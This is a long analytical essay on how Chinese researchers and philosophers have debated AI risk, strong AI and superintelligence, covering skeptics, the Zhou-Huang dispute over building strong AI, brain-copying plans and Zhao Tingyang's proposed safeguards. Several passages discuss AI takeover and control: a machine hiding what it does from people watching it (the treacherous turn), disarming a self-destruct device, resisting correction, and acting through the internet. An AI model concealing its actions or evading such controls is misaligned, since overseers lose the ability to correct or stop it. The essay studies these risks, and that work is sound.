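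Wang said the motive was money. Kurzweil wrote that he took 250 pills a day to stay alive until the singularity, and he sold longevity products to people who hoped to do the same. Wang also repeated Geoffrey James's list, from an article for the American broadcaster CBS, of eight methods Kurzweil supposedly used to sell "junk science". They included playing on fear, borrowing from popular culture and quoting famous people instead of giving evidence.

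Some of Wang's criticism of Kurzweil is unfair. Wang said that Kurzweil had no research background and did not mention that Google had hired him in 2012 to work on machine learning and language. He also accused Kurzweil of frightening people with machines that would destroy humanity, although Kurzweil's forecast was hopeful. Even if all the charges were true, they would only be a reason not to take Kurzweil's word. They would not discredit Hawking or Bostrom, who did not sell vitamins.

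### What the machines of the day could do

Wang's last question concerned his own field: how far AI had come and whether people should worry. The usable applications in 2015 were speech recognition, image classification, machine translation, predicting which advertisements people would click on, and simple question answering. Many of them disappointed their users. Speech recognisers made many mistakes with children, old people and strong regional accents. Translation from Spanish into English had made some progress, but translation from Chinese or Arabic was much weaker. Wang included a picture of machine translation in everyday use, in which the English text was an error message from the translation server. When he considered whether robots would become more intelligent than people within ten years, or even wipe them out, he wrote that he expected to see more failures like the one in the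 picture.

Wang credited deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) with better accuracy, which he attributed to large amounts of data and models with more parameters. He said it had brought no breakthrough in reasoning, logic, planning or robotics. He quoted Eduard Hovy, a Carnegie Mellon professor, who wanted to know what "bought" meant to a computer in the sentence "Xiaoming bought a car" and did not care whether a classifier improved by another one per cent. Wang concluded that there was no need to worry at all. He ended with a joke from Justine Cassell, who studies conversation between people and machines, that the robots' batteries will run out if people wait twenty minutes.

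Wei Hui, the Fudan computer scientist who spoke in Shanghai in 2017, thought people had badly underestimated the complexity of human intelligence. According to Wenhui Bao, he said that people discover the difficulty only when they try to simulate it.

Song-Chun Zhu, a professor of statistics and computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles, worked this view out in much more detail. He had studied computer vision for more than twenty years. In the autumn of 2017 he argued in Chinese that AI had split into six fields and that many people now mistook deep learning, one method in one of those fields, for the whole. *AI: The Era of Big Integration*, an English version of the same argument, contrasts a parrot with a wild crow in a Japanese city. The parrot repeats what it has often heard without connecting the words to anything in the world, much like the chatbots of the time.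 The crow wants to eat a nut it can't crack. It drops the nut on the road, where cars crush it, but the traffic makes the nut dangerous to fetch. The crow watches a junction, works out how the lights, cars and pedestrians affect one another, drops its next nut on a crossing, and walks out to eat when the cars stop.

Nobody trained the crow on millions of labelled examples, and it could not learn about traffic through repeated trial and error, because a mistake could kill it. It also applied what it had learned at one junction to another. Zhu estimated that its brain used 0.1 to 0.2 watts. He thought that current methods, which he called "big data for small tasks", could not produce this kind of intelligence, because a model trained on one narrow task could not apply its knowledge to other tasks or explain its outputs. He wanted "small data for big tasks", built around common sense about physical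 objects and other people.

Zhu thought human-level AI could be near. He took the crow as proof that a solution existed, and he told his English readers that "we are close to our goal" if researchers chose the right problems. In 2020 he moved to Beijing to direct an institute for general AI. In criticizing deep learning, he was arguing for another route to strong AI, so anyone who believed him had at least as much reason to ask whether the result would be safe.

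Most of the evidence in Wang's essay is now out of date. His ten-year forecast period ended in June 2025. By 2026, ordinary chatbots translate Chinese into fluent English, write and test computer programs, and can answer Hovy's question by saying that Xiaoming paid money and now owns a car. Hovy might still say that they don't understand it, but Wang could no longer use the question as an example of something a program cannot answer. The improvement came largely from more data and more parameters, which Wang had described without much excitement. He was right that robots would not exterminate anyone in those ten years, though few of the people he was answering had expected them to by 2025.

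The same systems also challenge part of Zhu's argument. Developers train a large language model on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, and the model turns out to be useful for many tasks. This is the parrot's method, and it has transferred between tasks far better than he expected. His complaint that such models cannot explain themselves holds up better, since researchers still understand only part of how they work. Having a robot look after itself in an unfamiliar city, as the crow does, would also be a much harder test than a conversation.

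Experts still put AGI some way off after ChatGPT. According to a text from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, ChatGPT was the first system to pass the Turing test, but real AGI may need another ten or even twenty years. In 2015 a forecast like that could be a reason to stop worrying, but twenty years is a short time to anyone who thinks the control problem is difficult.

### Does a machine need consciousness to be dangerous?

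Early in 2018 the Chinese Academy of Sciences held a public discussion of AI with four speakers and a biologist as host. The host asked whether machines could ever rule or exterminate people, as they do in *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. He Qing, an AI researcher, said no. He defined intelligence as the ability to choose reasonable actions under uncertainty, and noted that this definition doesn't mention consciousness. Based on how the AI systems he knew worked, he said, none of them could become conscious. He suggested looking at the question again in thirty years.

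Liu Feng, who studied the internet as a kind of brain, agreed that science offered no path to an independent machine consciousness. He told the audience that scientists and programmers produced every advance, so a conflict between people and AI would actually be a conflict between groups of people. When a listener asked whether the whole internet might wake up, Liu called such worries *qiren youtian* (杞人忧天), after the man of Qi in an old story who feared the sky would fall.

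The host disagreed. He said biologists were clear that consciousness has a material basis. He thought the main difference between a brain and a computer was complexity, so a complex enough computer might become conscious one day. Chen Xiaoliang, who ran a voice technology company, made a better objection. He pointed out that ruining a person doesn't require consciousness, because destroying their wealth is usually enough. He thought that AI tended to concentrate control, and that if one system came to run finance, self-driving cars and people's homes, the harm it could do would not depend directly on whether it was conscious.

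Chen had no theory of why a machine would do such harm, and he called his position neutral. But he dropped the assumption the other two relied on. He Qing's definition describes the kind of machine that worried Bostrom, one that acts on its own in situations nobody has foreseen.

The fourth speaker, Cai Xiongshan, talked mostly about law and policy, and was the only one to discuss forecasts. He said that researchers at a 2015 conference had given 2055 as a middle estimate for strong AI, while others thought it would never come. He added that the head of Peking University's computer science department thought it might take thirty years, and that a senior Stanford professor had told him he did not know and refused to guess. Cai repeated the well-known joke that fearing AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, then recommended Tegmark's *Life 3.0* as one of the more profound books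 on the subject.

### Fear, hype and money

Zhu was angrier than anyone on the panel. Relatives and friends had been sending him shocking headlines on WeChat, and he complained that discussion of AI had turned into "entertainment AI" (娱乐AI). He wrote that a physicist, unnamed but plainly Hawking, who had worked on black holes in the 1970s and had never studied AI, was periodically brought out to predict the end of humanity. In September 2017 he heard two radio presenters say that two Facebook computers had invented their own language and begun to improve themselves within seconds, until a terrified programmer unplugged them. Zhu compared the coverage to a party game in which a whispered message grows as it is passed along, and the people who started it end up frightening themselves.

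Zhu was equally annoyed by boasting. Companies' publicity departments were calling ordinary researchers "grand masters", and a new Chinese research academy had announced that it would crush America. His one example of real damage to research also involved overconfidence. In 2015 the American defence research agency DARPA held a robotics contest with a two-million-dollar first prize. Robots had to drive to a simulated disaster, open a door, close a valve, cut through a wall and climb some stairs. Zhu was in the audience and was impressed until he learned that teams of students were doing most of the seeing and deciding by remote control. According to him, members of Congress watched the robots and thought the problem was solved, so a large research programme lost its chance of funding.

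Other Chinese critics thought the popular fears were a distraction. In June 2017 Kai-Fu Lee wrote in the *New York Times* that the real threats were economic imbalance and a shift in global power. *Science & Technology Review* used his article to introduce Chinese readers to the two extremes of opinion on AI. Lee's worry was compatible with Hawking's, but attention and research money are limited, and someone who thinks mass unemployment is much more likely than a loss of control can reasonably want most of both devoted to unemployment.

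Whether the alarm did any damage is harder to establish. AI research has gone through "winters", when money and interest collapsed, but the usual explanation is that researchers had promised too much. None of these critics named a project in China that lost its funding over fears of extinction. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its national plan for AI in July 2017, less than three months after Hawking's speech in Beijing, and investment was growing quickly. If the warnings did cost the field some money, that would be a reason to word them carefully, but it would have no bearing on whether they were true.

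### What Tan Tieniu told the legislators

Tan Tieniu, a computer vision specialist and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, brought a version of these arguments to their most powerful audience. In 2018 he lectured on AI to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which exercises most of the powers of China's parliament between its annual sessions. DigiChina published an English translation, Tan (2018), *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*.

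Tan told the legislators that opinion was divided between an "angel camp" and a "devil camp", which held that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons and might set off a third world war. The only document he mentioned about these dangers was a report by Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and other institutions on the malicious use of AI by criminals and hostile states. He did not explain why a machine might escape control without anyone intending harm.

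Later, Tan listed popular misconceptions: that AI was the same thing as machine learning, that it had reached the level of a five-year-old and was about to overtake people completely, and that robots would rule the world and enslave people within thirty years. He said such mistakes would harm the development of AI. He complained just as much about people who expected general intelligence very soon and those who packaged ordinary products as AI to make money. At the end he asked for better public education to remove misunderstanding and panic.

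Tan called the move from specialised to general AI, which he equated with strong AI, the "inevitable trend" of the next generation. He described human-level intelligence in every respect as the field's grand ultimate goal. General AI was still in its starting phase, he said, because existing systems were weak at abstraction and reasoning, but two foreign competitors, DeepMind and Microsoft, were already working towards it. He mentioned the danger of machines ruling people only as a popular mistake.

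Tan did take regulation seriously. He listed a loss of control over safety or security among the problems that AI might cause, said that Chinese law was lagging behind, and called for rules to keep development secure, controllable and reliable. He mentioned the 23 Asilomar principles, which came out of a conference that Tegmark's institute organised in California in 2017, as an example of foreign researchers acting in time. He did not tell the legislators that one of these principles requires planning for the risks of AI, especially catastrophic or existential ones, in proportion to their expected impact.

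Three years later he returned to the subject with two colleagues in *人工智能伦理问题的现状分析与对策* ("Analysis of and responses to the current state of AI ethics"; Zhang Zhaoxiang, Zhang Jiyu and Tan Tieniu, 2021). They discuss ten kinds of risk. Their example of the first, risk to life and health, is the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. They say that Uber had designed the system to ignore obstacles it classified as things like leaves or plastic bags, to make the ride more comfortable for passengers. The other nine are discrimination, privacy, opaque decisions, false news, unfair competition, the growing power of algorithms, unemployment, security flaws, and AI weapons that could threaten human life and world peace. The weapons are the closest the paper comes to a catastrophic risk. It does not discuss strong AI as a future danger, the loss of control over a superintelligence, or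 extinction.

Zhang, Zhang and Tan give a reason for concentrating on the present. They use the American philosopher James Moor's classification of machines, which runs from those whose actions merely have ethical effects to "full ethical agents" with free will. They argue that the law should treat AI as a tool because it is still weak and has no free will. That makes sense for deciding who should pay compensation after an accident, but it doesn't address Bostrom's problem, which doesn't depend on free will. The paper is about ethics and regulation in 2021, so leaving out long-term risk isn't the same as denying it. Still, Tan had two opportunities to explain that risk to people concerned with policy and didn't do so either time.

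### Distance as a reason to wait

The warners' reply, put most briefly in the Asilomar principle, is that if a loss is large enough, even a small or distant chance of it can justify some work now, provided that the work reduces the chance. The guesswork in Kurzweil's dates doesn't refute this, because uncertainty about when something will happen doesn't show that it is far off. The disappointing results of speech recognisers don't refute it either, unless they show that the chance is close to zero. In China, a Peking University group, Liu, Zhang and colleagues, drew the practical conclusion in 2021 and called for full preparation for an unknown era of strong AI.

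The reply holds only if early work does some good, which is its weak point. If nobody knows how a strong AI will be built, safety research may prepare for the wrong kind of system, and it could be sensible to wait until the design is clearer. This is probably the best argument available to He Qing and to the people who joked about Mars, though none of them made it. Yudkowsky's case gives it some support. He started earlier than almost anyone and thought neural networks were a poor foundation for AI, but the leading systems of 2026 are neural networks.

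At a DARPA meeting on whether robots would endanger humanity, Zhu proposed a way to make machines behave well. He said that the ancient Chinese had already solved the problem in the character *de* (德), "virtue". He read the left side of the character as a crossroads, where someone has to choose, and the right side as "ten" and "eye" above a heart, meaning that many people are watching the choice the heart makes. He concluded that a robot should predict how people would react before it acts, and go ahead only if they would approve. This requires a good model of what other people think and want, which Zhu's laboratory was trying to build.

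The proposal is closer to the value problem than anything in Wang's essay or Tan's lecture. But a machine that can predict disapproval can avoid it either by behaving well or by hiding what it does, and Bostrom's treacherous turn depends on such concealment. Zhu was well placed to notice this difficulty, since he had described birds that hide their food only when no other animal is looking.

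## The dispute over whether to build strong AI

In a two-page note in the China Computer Federation's magazine in January 2018, Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, agreed with the sceptics that the successes of the time were in weak AI. But he also worried about strong AI, and thought researchers should not try to build it. Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, replied in the next issue with a note of the same length. He believed he had found a way to build strong AI and wanted to go ahead.

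Three years later, Huang and six colleagues summarised both notes, in a clause or two each, in the introduction to *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Huang, a party to the dispute, therefore helped write both summaries, and they convey each man's conclusion more reliably than his reasoning. Huang's reasons are easier to recover because he also gave them elsewhere.

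### Zhou's case against trying

According to the summary, Zhou made three points:

1. AI owed its recent progress to weak AI.
2. Mainstream academic research did not aim at strong AI.
3. Strong AI was something to worry about.

Zhou advised against actively researching strong AI because of a worry that the summary does not specify. He may have had in mind a machine with a will of its own, the loss of control that Bostrom described, or something else.

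The first two points suggest that researchers would have given up little by not pursuing strong AI, since they could have gone on improving all the useful products of the day. These points don't show that anyone ought to hold back, because a field can neglect work that is well worth doing. But even a small chance of catastrophe may justify a precaution that requires so little sacrifice. The main difficulty with early safety research is that it may prepare for the wrong kind of machine. Zhou's advice avoids this difficulty because researchers can refrain from building a machine without knowing how it would work.

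Zhou's advice, as Huang's group summarizes it, was mild. Zhou did "not recommend" that researchers take up strong AI on their own initiative. The group mentions no law and no limit on ordinary machine learning.

Some of Huang's other colleagues had already raised similar objections in person, when he sat on a panel in Beijing in May 2017 about whether big data and deep learning could lead to general AI. The events website Huodongjia published the transcript as *2017GAITC唇枪舌战* (2017). Only Luo Jiebo of the University of Rochester objected because of the danger. He said that consciousness had evolved for survival, and that AI should not have it unless people wanted it to wipe them out. Chen Baoquan of Shandong University thought too much talk of strong AI was a waste of time while researchers were still working on pattern recognition. He said anyone serious about it should define the new species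 before deciding how to make it. Yan Shuicheng, who ran AI research at the security company 360, wanted industry to stick to weak AI and leave strong AI to universities until someone there had succeeded.

### Why Huang wanted it built

The summary of Huang's note also gives three separate reasons: people cannot confine themselves to weak AI, the evolution of intelligence is unstoppable, and ultimate scientific questions such as the mystery of consciousness remain unanswered. Neither of the last two depends on the other. The scientific questions, for example, would be a reason to build strong AI even if people could easily stop its development.

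On the panel, Huang added a practical reason to pursue general AI. He said computers had changed the world because the same machine can do different jobs with different software, and AI would need to become general in the same way to serve as a platform for every kind of application. He did not object to companies making money from narrow products, but he thought the discipline must adopt general AI as its long-term goal.

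The host read out six things that Kai-Fu Lee thought deep learning could not manage: reasoning across fields, abstraction, knowing why something is so, self-awareness, a sense of beauty, and emotion. Huang rejected the list as too human-centred. He saw no reason why a machine could not do all six, since human intelligence could. Yan doubted that anyone would accept a robot's hug as real affection, and Huang replied that human feelings are themselves only products of nerve impulses. He expected machines to develop a consciousness unlike that of humans, and thought people could communicate with it as they do with animals.

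Huang had first made the case to general readers in January 2015, the month of Urban's post, in a *China Reading Weekly* newspaper essay titled "Can humans build a 'super brain'?" Logogram's newsletter article *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* summarises the essay. Huang saw no barrier in principle to approximating a human brain, either physically or in simulation. In his view, such a machine could then surpass people because it would have better components than a biological brain, and could run without rest, work together with any number of similar machines, and improve itself. He thought that technology was advancing exponentially and that people would know by 2025 whether machines could overtake them.

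He was hopeful about what would follow. He thought a super brain might be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people, and might help them escape the limits of their bodies and join a grander evolution. But he admitted that he could be too optimistic, and that it remained to be seen whether people would meet angels or devils. He ended with his own Classical Chinese version of Turing's remark that we can see only a short distance ahead, but can see plenty there that needs to be done.

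Huang accepted that strong AI could be dangerous, and Zhou, as far as the summary shows, did not think it was impossible. They disagreed about what to do when nobody can tell in advance whether a strong AI will be good or harmful. Zhou saw that uncertainty as a reason to hold off, while Huang thought work could start despite it.

### Copying a brain before understanding it

Huang told the panel that he had suddenly realised in 2014 that a technical route to general AI existed, though he did not claim it was the only one. The review article *Brain-like Machine* (Huang, Yu and Liu, 2019) describes the route most fully. It rejects the common belief that engineers must understand intelligence before they can make it, because understanding a brain is harder than copying one. It proposes copying the brain's structure, training the copy until it does what a brain does, and working out the explanation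 last. It cites deep learning as a precedent, since engineers knew the layout of their networks and got good results without being able to explain them.

The first step is to map a brain. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons of several hundred types, and each connects to thousands of others. But Huang and his co-authors argued that the brain is a finite physical object, so no technical obstacle to mapping it is insurmountable. By 2019 the best results came from fruit flies. A Japanese university had announced a three-dimensional model of a fly's neural network with more than 100,000 neurons, and another team had imaged an entire fly brain at the nanometre scale in three days. An American programme set out in 2016 to reverse-engineer one cubic millimetre of mammalian cortex. The review forecasts a detailed map of the human brain within twenty years.

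The second step is to build hardware that behaves like the neurons and the synapses, the junctions between them. The simplest useful model treats a neuron as a leaky electrical store:

τ · du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R · I

Here *u* is the voltage across the cell's membrane, *u_rest* is its value at rest, *I* is the current arriving from other neurons, *R* is the cell's resistance, and τ sets how quickly the charge leaks away. When *u* passes a threshold, the neuron sends out a brief pulse, or spike, and its voltage drops back. In 1998 Bi Guoqiang and Poo Muming showed that a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron repeatedly fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if the order is reversed. Ordinary artificial neural networks leave out most of this timing.

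Several groups had built such hardware by 2019, though none came near the size of a human brain.

| System | Neurons | Connections | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth (IBM, 2014) | 1 million | 256 million | one chip, using 65 milliwatts |
| BrainScaleS (Heidelberg, 2016) | 4 million | 1 billion | about 10,000 times biological speed |
| Tianji, second generation (Tsinghua, 2017) | about 40,000 | about 10 million | runs both spiking and ordinary networks |
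| SpiNNaker (Manchester, 2018) | 1 to 10 billion, in theory | not given | about a million conventional processor cores, simple neuron models, biological speed |
| Human brain | about 100 billion | about 100 trillion | |

Simulating the brain on ordinary supercomputers was no easier. Huang and colleagues estimated that simulating a human brain in real time, even with the simple model above, would take about a hundred supercomputers as powerful as China's Sunway TaihuLight.

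The third step, training, follows Turing's 1950 proposal to build a machine like a child's brain and then educate it. Huang held that this education must come from rich data. He told the panel that human intelligence was itself the product of big data, because the environment had shaped the brain throughout evolution. Very little of this step existed by 2019, and none of the following examples was a copy of a whole brain that had learned to do what the original could. The American biologist Gerald Edelman's group had built machines with about 100,000 simulated neurons in some fifty brain areas, which they used to study how a rodent learns its way through a maze. A related system played robot football and once won all five games against a Carnegie Mellon team. In 2018 researchers at Tsinghua found a way to train spiking networks with the error-correction method that deep learning uses.

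The technology was most advanced for the last step, running the machine faster than biology. BrainScaleS already ran a few million neurons faster than biological ones. Huang's university had made an artificial retina that sends up to 40,000 pulses a second, while a primate's retina averages a few dozen at most. The artificial retina could read writing on a fast-spinning blade.

The plan assumes that a sufficiently accurate copy of the brain will produce general intelligence once trained, which nobody had tested on any of these machines. The review doesn't establish how accurate the copy must be. The human brain is good evidence that some arrangement of neurons can produce general intelligence, but it doesn't show that engineers can do the same without chemistry, hormones or a body.

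Large language models then reached much of the generality Huang wanted without a map of any brain. Huang was partly right about the method. In 2017 he told the panel that neural networks and big data were the right direction, while Luo thought deep learning would take a machine no further than the level of a five-year-old. But the 2019 review calls the simulation of neural networks on ordinary computers a stopgap that would be hard to scale up, and developers have since scaled it up enormously. By 2026 the institute Huang chairs was publishing on the same method. According to the headline of Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, he declared that the path to AGI had been found, and the article is about predicting the next small unit of text, image or video. Brain-like machines remain a second option. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, from Georgetown University's research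 centre CSET, describes a Chinese policy of investing in both language models and more brain-inspired approaches.

### Whether abstention could have worked

Zhou's advice protects people only if nearly everyone capable of building strong AI follows it, a weakness Yudkowsky also saw in laws. Huang rejected it within a month, and the foreign companies Tan mentioned to the legislators were already pursuing general AI. Public opinion was not much help either, since most people who answered Zeng and Sun's 2021 survey wanted strong AI developed.

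Zhou could reply that a norm is worth having even if some people break it. In November 2018 the Chinese biologist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him, a court in Shenzhen sent him to prison, and years passed without anyone else claiming to have done the same. Strong AI would also need large teams and a lot of money, so if most good researchers stayed away, the others would make slower progress.

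The comparison with gene editing is limited. One gene-edited child has little effect on everybody else, but a single uncontrolled superintelligence might be enough to cause a catastrophe. A machine that can do most jobs would also bring far larger profits than He Jiankui could have earned. And when restraint is voluntary, the most cautious people tend to stop first. A norm that most researchers followed would probably have given them more time, which is valuable if somebody uses it to work on control, but Zhou's advice, as summarised, doesn't mention that work.

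The boundary between weak and strong AI was harder to draw. Zha Hongbin, a colleague of Huang's at Peking University, told the 2017 panel that researchers must keep the two apart, and he used understanding as the test. He said a translation program could handle complicated articles by applying rules and training data, but nobody would claim that it understood them. A machine that did understand them would be strong AI. This test, which seemed clear enough in 2017, is hard to apply to a program that translates an article, answers questions about it and points out a mistake in its argument, because people disagree about whether such a program understands anything.

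Language models also reached this point without any single moment when their makers had to decide to pursue strong AI. Predicting the next word looks like a narrow task, and a researcher could have worked on it in 2018 while following Zhou's advice exactly. Some of the companies involved did want AGI, but the method would have worked just as well for people who didn't. Zhou was right that progress came from weak AI, but that work also led to much more general systems, so the mainstream's lack of interest in building strong AI offered little protection. Choosing not to build general systems had also become expensive, because customers were now paying for them.

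Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research at Tsinghua University, raised a different doubt at a conference in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. According to Logogram, he said people had expected to lose control of robots only when they approached human intelligence, but had already lost it while the machines were still rudimentary. He was referring to neural networks whose behaviour nobody could properly control. If he was right, not building strong AI might limit the problem but would not remove it.

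Zhou's best reply is that regulators could limit what a machine can do in tests or how much computing power goes into training it, rather than asking whether it is "strong", and lift the limits once its makers show that they can control it. Such limits need enforcement, which makes them much more demanding than advice to colleagues. A version of this idea appears in an open letter that called for a temporary "prohibition" on developing superintelligence. The letter prompted China Daily's interview with Zeng Yi, *Superintelligence development* (2026), whose headline continues "Better slow than sorry". The letter's limit is higher than Zhou's, since it applies to machines beyond the human level, and its signatories asked for a pause, whereas Zhou advised against starting.

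### What follows if nobody can stop it

Huang's claim that the evolution of intelligence is unstoppable may mean that somebody will build strong AI sooner or later, which is plausible if strong AI is physically possible and very useful. It may also mean that nothing anyone does will affect when strong AI arrives, who builds it or how. Huang can't have believed the second version, or he would have had no reason to urge his discipline to adopt strong AI as a goal.

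Only the second meaning would make Zhou's advice pointless. If strong AI is certain to come but people can influence the date, they still have to decide whether they want it in ten years or fifty. Death is also certain, but that is no reason to bring it about sooner. Believing that strong AI is inevitable can also help make it so. If each laboratory builds it because it expects the others to, all of them will, including those that would have preferred to wait.

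Building strong AI sooner would be safer in some cases. One is Yudkowsky's strategy of having a careful group finish first, if that group can then do something about its careless rivals. But this is a reason to be careful as well as fast, and those aims conflict in a race. Sooner might also be safer because an early strong AI might have to run on hardware barely powerful enough for it, which would give people time to react as it improved. If people waited for faster chips, the first strong AI might be far more capable from the start.

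Huang's route does badly on this second point. He wanted hardware that runs much faster than the brain. At BrainScaleS's speed, a copy of a human brain would do a year of thinking in 53 minutes, so it would remain merely as capable as a person for hardly any time. His plan to build the machine before explaining how it works makes things worse. He and his co-authors point out that engineers have often built things that way, but most of those things could not resist attempts to correct them.

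Huang's best answer would be that researchers learn to control a technology by working with it. Work on the safety of language models became much more concrete once there were language models to study, and someone who had followed Zhou's advice in 2018 would have had no strong AI to test ideas on. Copying brains also has stages that outsiders can see, since it needs expensive microscopes and special chips and would presumably reach a mouse before a person. Huang could run each copy at biological speed and study it until he understood it before moving to a larger brain or a faster speed. This programme would be much more cautious than the one in the review, and by agreeing to wait between stages, Huang would accept part of Zhou's case.

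Even then, one disagreement would remain that brain maps and faster chips could not settle. In the 2015 essay, Huang hoped that people would merge into something greater than themselves, and he seems to have thought that the replacement of humans in their present form could be a success. Someone who wants humans to continue much as they are, and to keep control of their own affairs, could call the same outcome a catastrophe.

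## Philosophers and historians on whether AI threatens humanity

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, did not share Huang's hopes for what might replace people. In April 2018 the journal *Philosophical Trends* (哲学动态) published his essay on the "near worries" and "distant cares" (近忧, 远虑) of the AI revolution. The title plays on Confucius's saying that people who give no thought to the distant future will soon have worries close at hand. Zhao feared that AI would bring about a *biantian* (变天), literally a change in the sky, which can also mean a change of regime. Yuan (2021), in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings*, quotes him as saying that this would be the irremediable end of humanity, or at least of human history. The end of human history comes close to the permanent loss of prospects that Chinese translators kept leaving out.

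Jeffrey Ding, then studying Chinese AI policy at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, translated the essay into English. Ding had never heard of Zhao until a friend sent him the essay, but a professor of political philosophy told him that Zhao was very influential in China. In *The Bostrom of China*, Ding presented the essay as a reply to people who believed that nobody in China discussed AI ethics.

### Zhao's worries and his three conditions

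Ding lists four near-term worries of Zhao's, none of which depends on machines becoming more intelligent than people. One is a paradox about self-driving cars, which Zhao distinguishes from the trolley problem (whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five). Another is unemployment, where he thinks Marx failed to foresee high technology. The other two are AI weapons and people becoming alienated from one another.

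Zhao's more distant worry was superintelligence, which he considered an existential risk. The first of the basic safety conditions he wanted in place was boundless energy, for instance from extremely efficient solar power, so that people and machines would not need to compete for resources. The Earth receives about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight and humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts of power, so the supply is more than 8,000 times the demand. But a machine that began with humanity's present consumption and doubled it every two years would need all the sunlight on Earth after about thirteen doublings, or 26 years, and it would be competing with farmers for sunlight well before that.

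Energy is also only one of the things a machine might need. Even with abundant electricity, Bostrom's hypothetical pi-calculating AI would still need metal and land for its computers and have a reason to prevent a shutdown. Abundant energy might do more to reduce conflict among people, by giving them one less thing to fight over.

Zhao's second condition is a kind of self-destruct bomb that goes off if an AI system tries to modify its own programming. This is more promising because it doesn't require anyone to know the machine's goals. It targets the step in Bostrom's argument where a machine improves itself, and it works automatically, whereas a kill switch depends on someone noticing the danger in time.

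The designer would first have to decide what counts as a modification. A machine that learns is always changing itself, and in a neural network, learning changes the numbers that largely determine its behavior. If the bomb ignores learning, a great deal can change without setting it off, but if learning sets it off, the machine can't learn. The machine could also write a better program on another computer instead of changing its own, or persuade a person to do it. A machine clever enough to redesign itself may also be clever enough to disarm the bomb, and, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, it would have a reason to wait until it can. The device would still be worth having, but it would probably work best against a machine that is only slightly too capable.

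The bomb also makes a product less useful, so companies and armies would be tempted to leave it out. Zhao's third condition might deal with that. He had long argued for a world order based on the old Chinese idea of *tianxia* (天下), "all under heaven", which treats the whole world as one political community with no outsiders. According to Ding, he thought superintelligence required a new politics of this kind. Such an order could require the bomb everywhere, and no country would have to build dangerous machines for fear that a rival would.

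But Zhao's world order would have to exist before superintelligence does. States have never agreed to anything like it, and laboratories can keep developing AI without any agreement. Other governments might also suspect that China would lead a world order with a Chinese name. Whoever ran the order would control the most powerful machines on Earth with no rival to check them, so people would need strong reasons to trust it. Zhao was right that safety devices are of little use if rivalry stops people from installing them, but his solution depends on first creating a world order, which is a harder problem.

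### Why Zhao did not want machines to learn human values

In a paper published the following January, *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness*, Zhao (2019) traced the danger to self-consciousness rather than to the machine's capacity. He argued that an AI that could reflect on its own system would know how to remake it with new rules. If it also invented its own language, as powerful as human natural language, it could do anything it liked. This helps to explain the bomb, which is meant to stop the machine the moment it begins to remake itself.

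Zhao added that AI would be most dangerous if it could learn human desires, emotions and values, because all hostility is based on them. Yudkowsky and Bostrom recommended almost the opposite, which was to find a way to give a powerful machine good values.

Zhao's claim doesn't account for all the danger, since Urban's Turry kills everyone without any hostility. But Zhao was right that human values are mixed. People value loyalty, revenge, status and power as well as kindness, and a machine that learned from human behaviour would learn about all of them. Language models learn from human writing, which shows all of these values. A defender of value loading would say that only the good values should go in, but would then have to say who chooses them, which is the political question that Zhao wanted *tianxia* to answer.

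### Jiang Xiaoyuan's tiger

Jiang Xiaoyuan, the historian who expected loss of control to begin with strong AI, had been warning newspaper readers for three years by then. In an April 2015 article by Liu Liyuan, he called AI and bioengineering the two most dangerous things people were doing. He rejected the argument that a machine made in imitation of people can never surpass them, saying that no theorem proved this and that children are sometimes cleverer than their parents.

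Jiang had a board-game program that improved by studying strong players' games on the internet. He won fewer than 20 per cent of his games against it until he found a line of play from the Ming dynasty that was missing from the online databases, after which he won 70 per cent. A programmer could have added a rule telling the program to learn from an opponent who kept beating it. Jiang wondered whether a program might one day write such a rule for itself, and thought that would be frightening. He admitted that he had no example, but feared that people might not recognise the first one until it was too late.

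Li Jie, who directed a centre for intelligent maintenance at the University of Cincinnati, replied in the same article that AI learns only within its program. He said software does not think for itself, because somebody always has to write it. He thought a machine might beat one person but was unlikely to surpass the wisdom of a whole society. Two and a half years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and became better than any person by playing against itself, so an opening missing from the databases would not have helped a human opponent. Li could still point out that people had written the learning method and that the program could only play Go.

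Chen Zifu, a doctoral student in the history of science who had trained in computing, agreed with Li that the Terminator was far away. He pointed out that scientists did not understand how even a nematode with only 302 neurons works. But he found it frightening that nobody knew what machines would learn or how they would use it. He said that human knowledge contains many conflicting values, and that people could not control which ones a machine would form from it. Chen raised the problem of values three years before Zhao, and did not claim that machines had to become conscious first.

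Jiang also argued that a program could do harm without a body. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots had limited intelligence because their brains had to fit inside their bodies. Jiang thought the internet had removed that limit, since a program could run on thousands of computers. It would not need arms either, because it could order a product and have it assembled.

Two years later, in July 2017, Jiang put his case to scientists at a round table in Shanghai, before an audience of about 300. It was part of the same event at which Yu Hai answered Harari. Jiang and Yu, a sociologist at Fudan University, faced the computer scientist Wei Hui and Lin Longnian, a neuroscientist at East China Normal University. Wenhui Bao printed the discussion.

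Jiang started with jobs. AI experts often said that new technology creates new work, but they also said that machines could eventually do more than 90 per cent of jobs, and he asked whether that 90 per cent included the new jobs. He believed that mass unemployment would make society irreversibly unstable and might end with AI destroying humanity. During the audience's questions, he said the instability would come from people without work having unlimited time to build up resentment. He did not explain how this resentment could lead to AI destroying humanity.

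Yu said that the highest principle for human society was existence, and quoted the *Book of Changes*, in which the great virtue of heaven and earth is to give life. A technology that ended in extinction would violate that principle. Lin objected that extinction was not certain. He said there was a 50 per cent chance that the machines would wipe out people and an equal chance that people would wipe out the machines. Jiang asked why anyone would build such machines in that case, and said that some technologies had to be stopped at the source.

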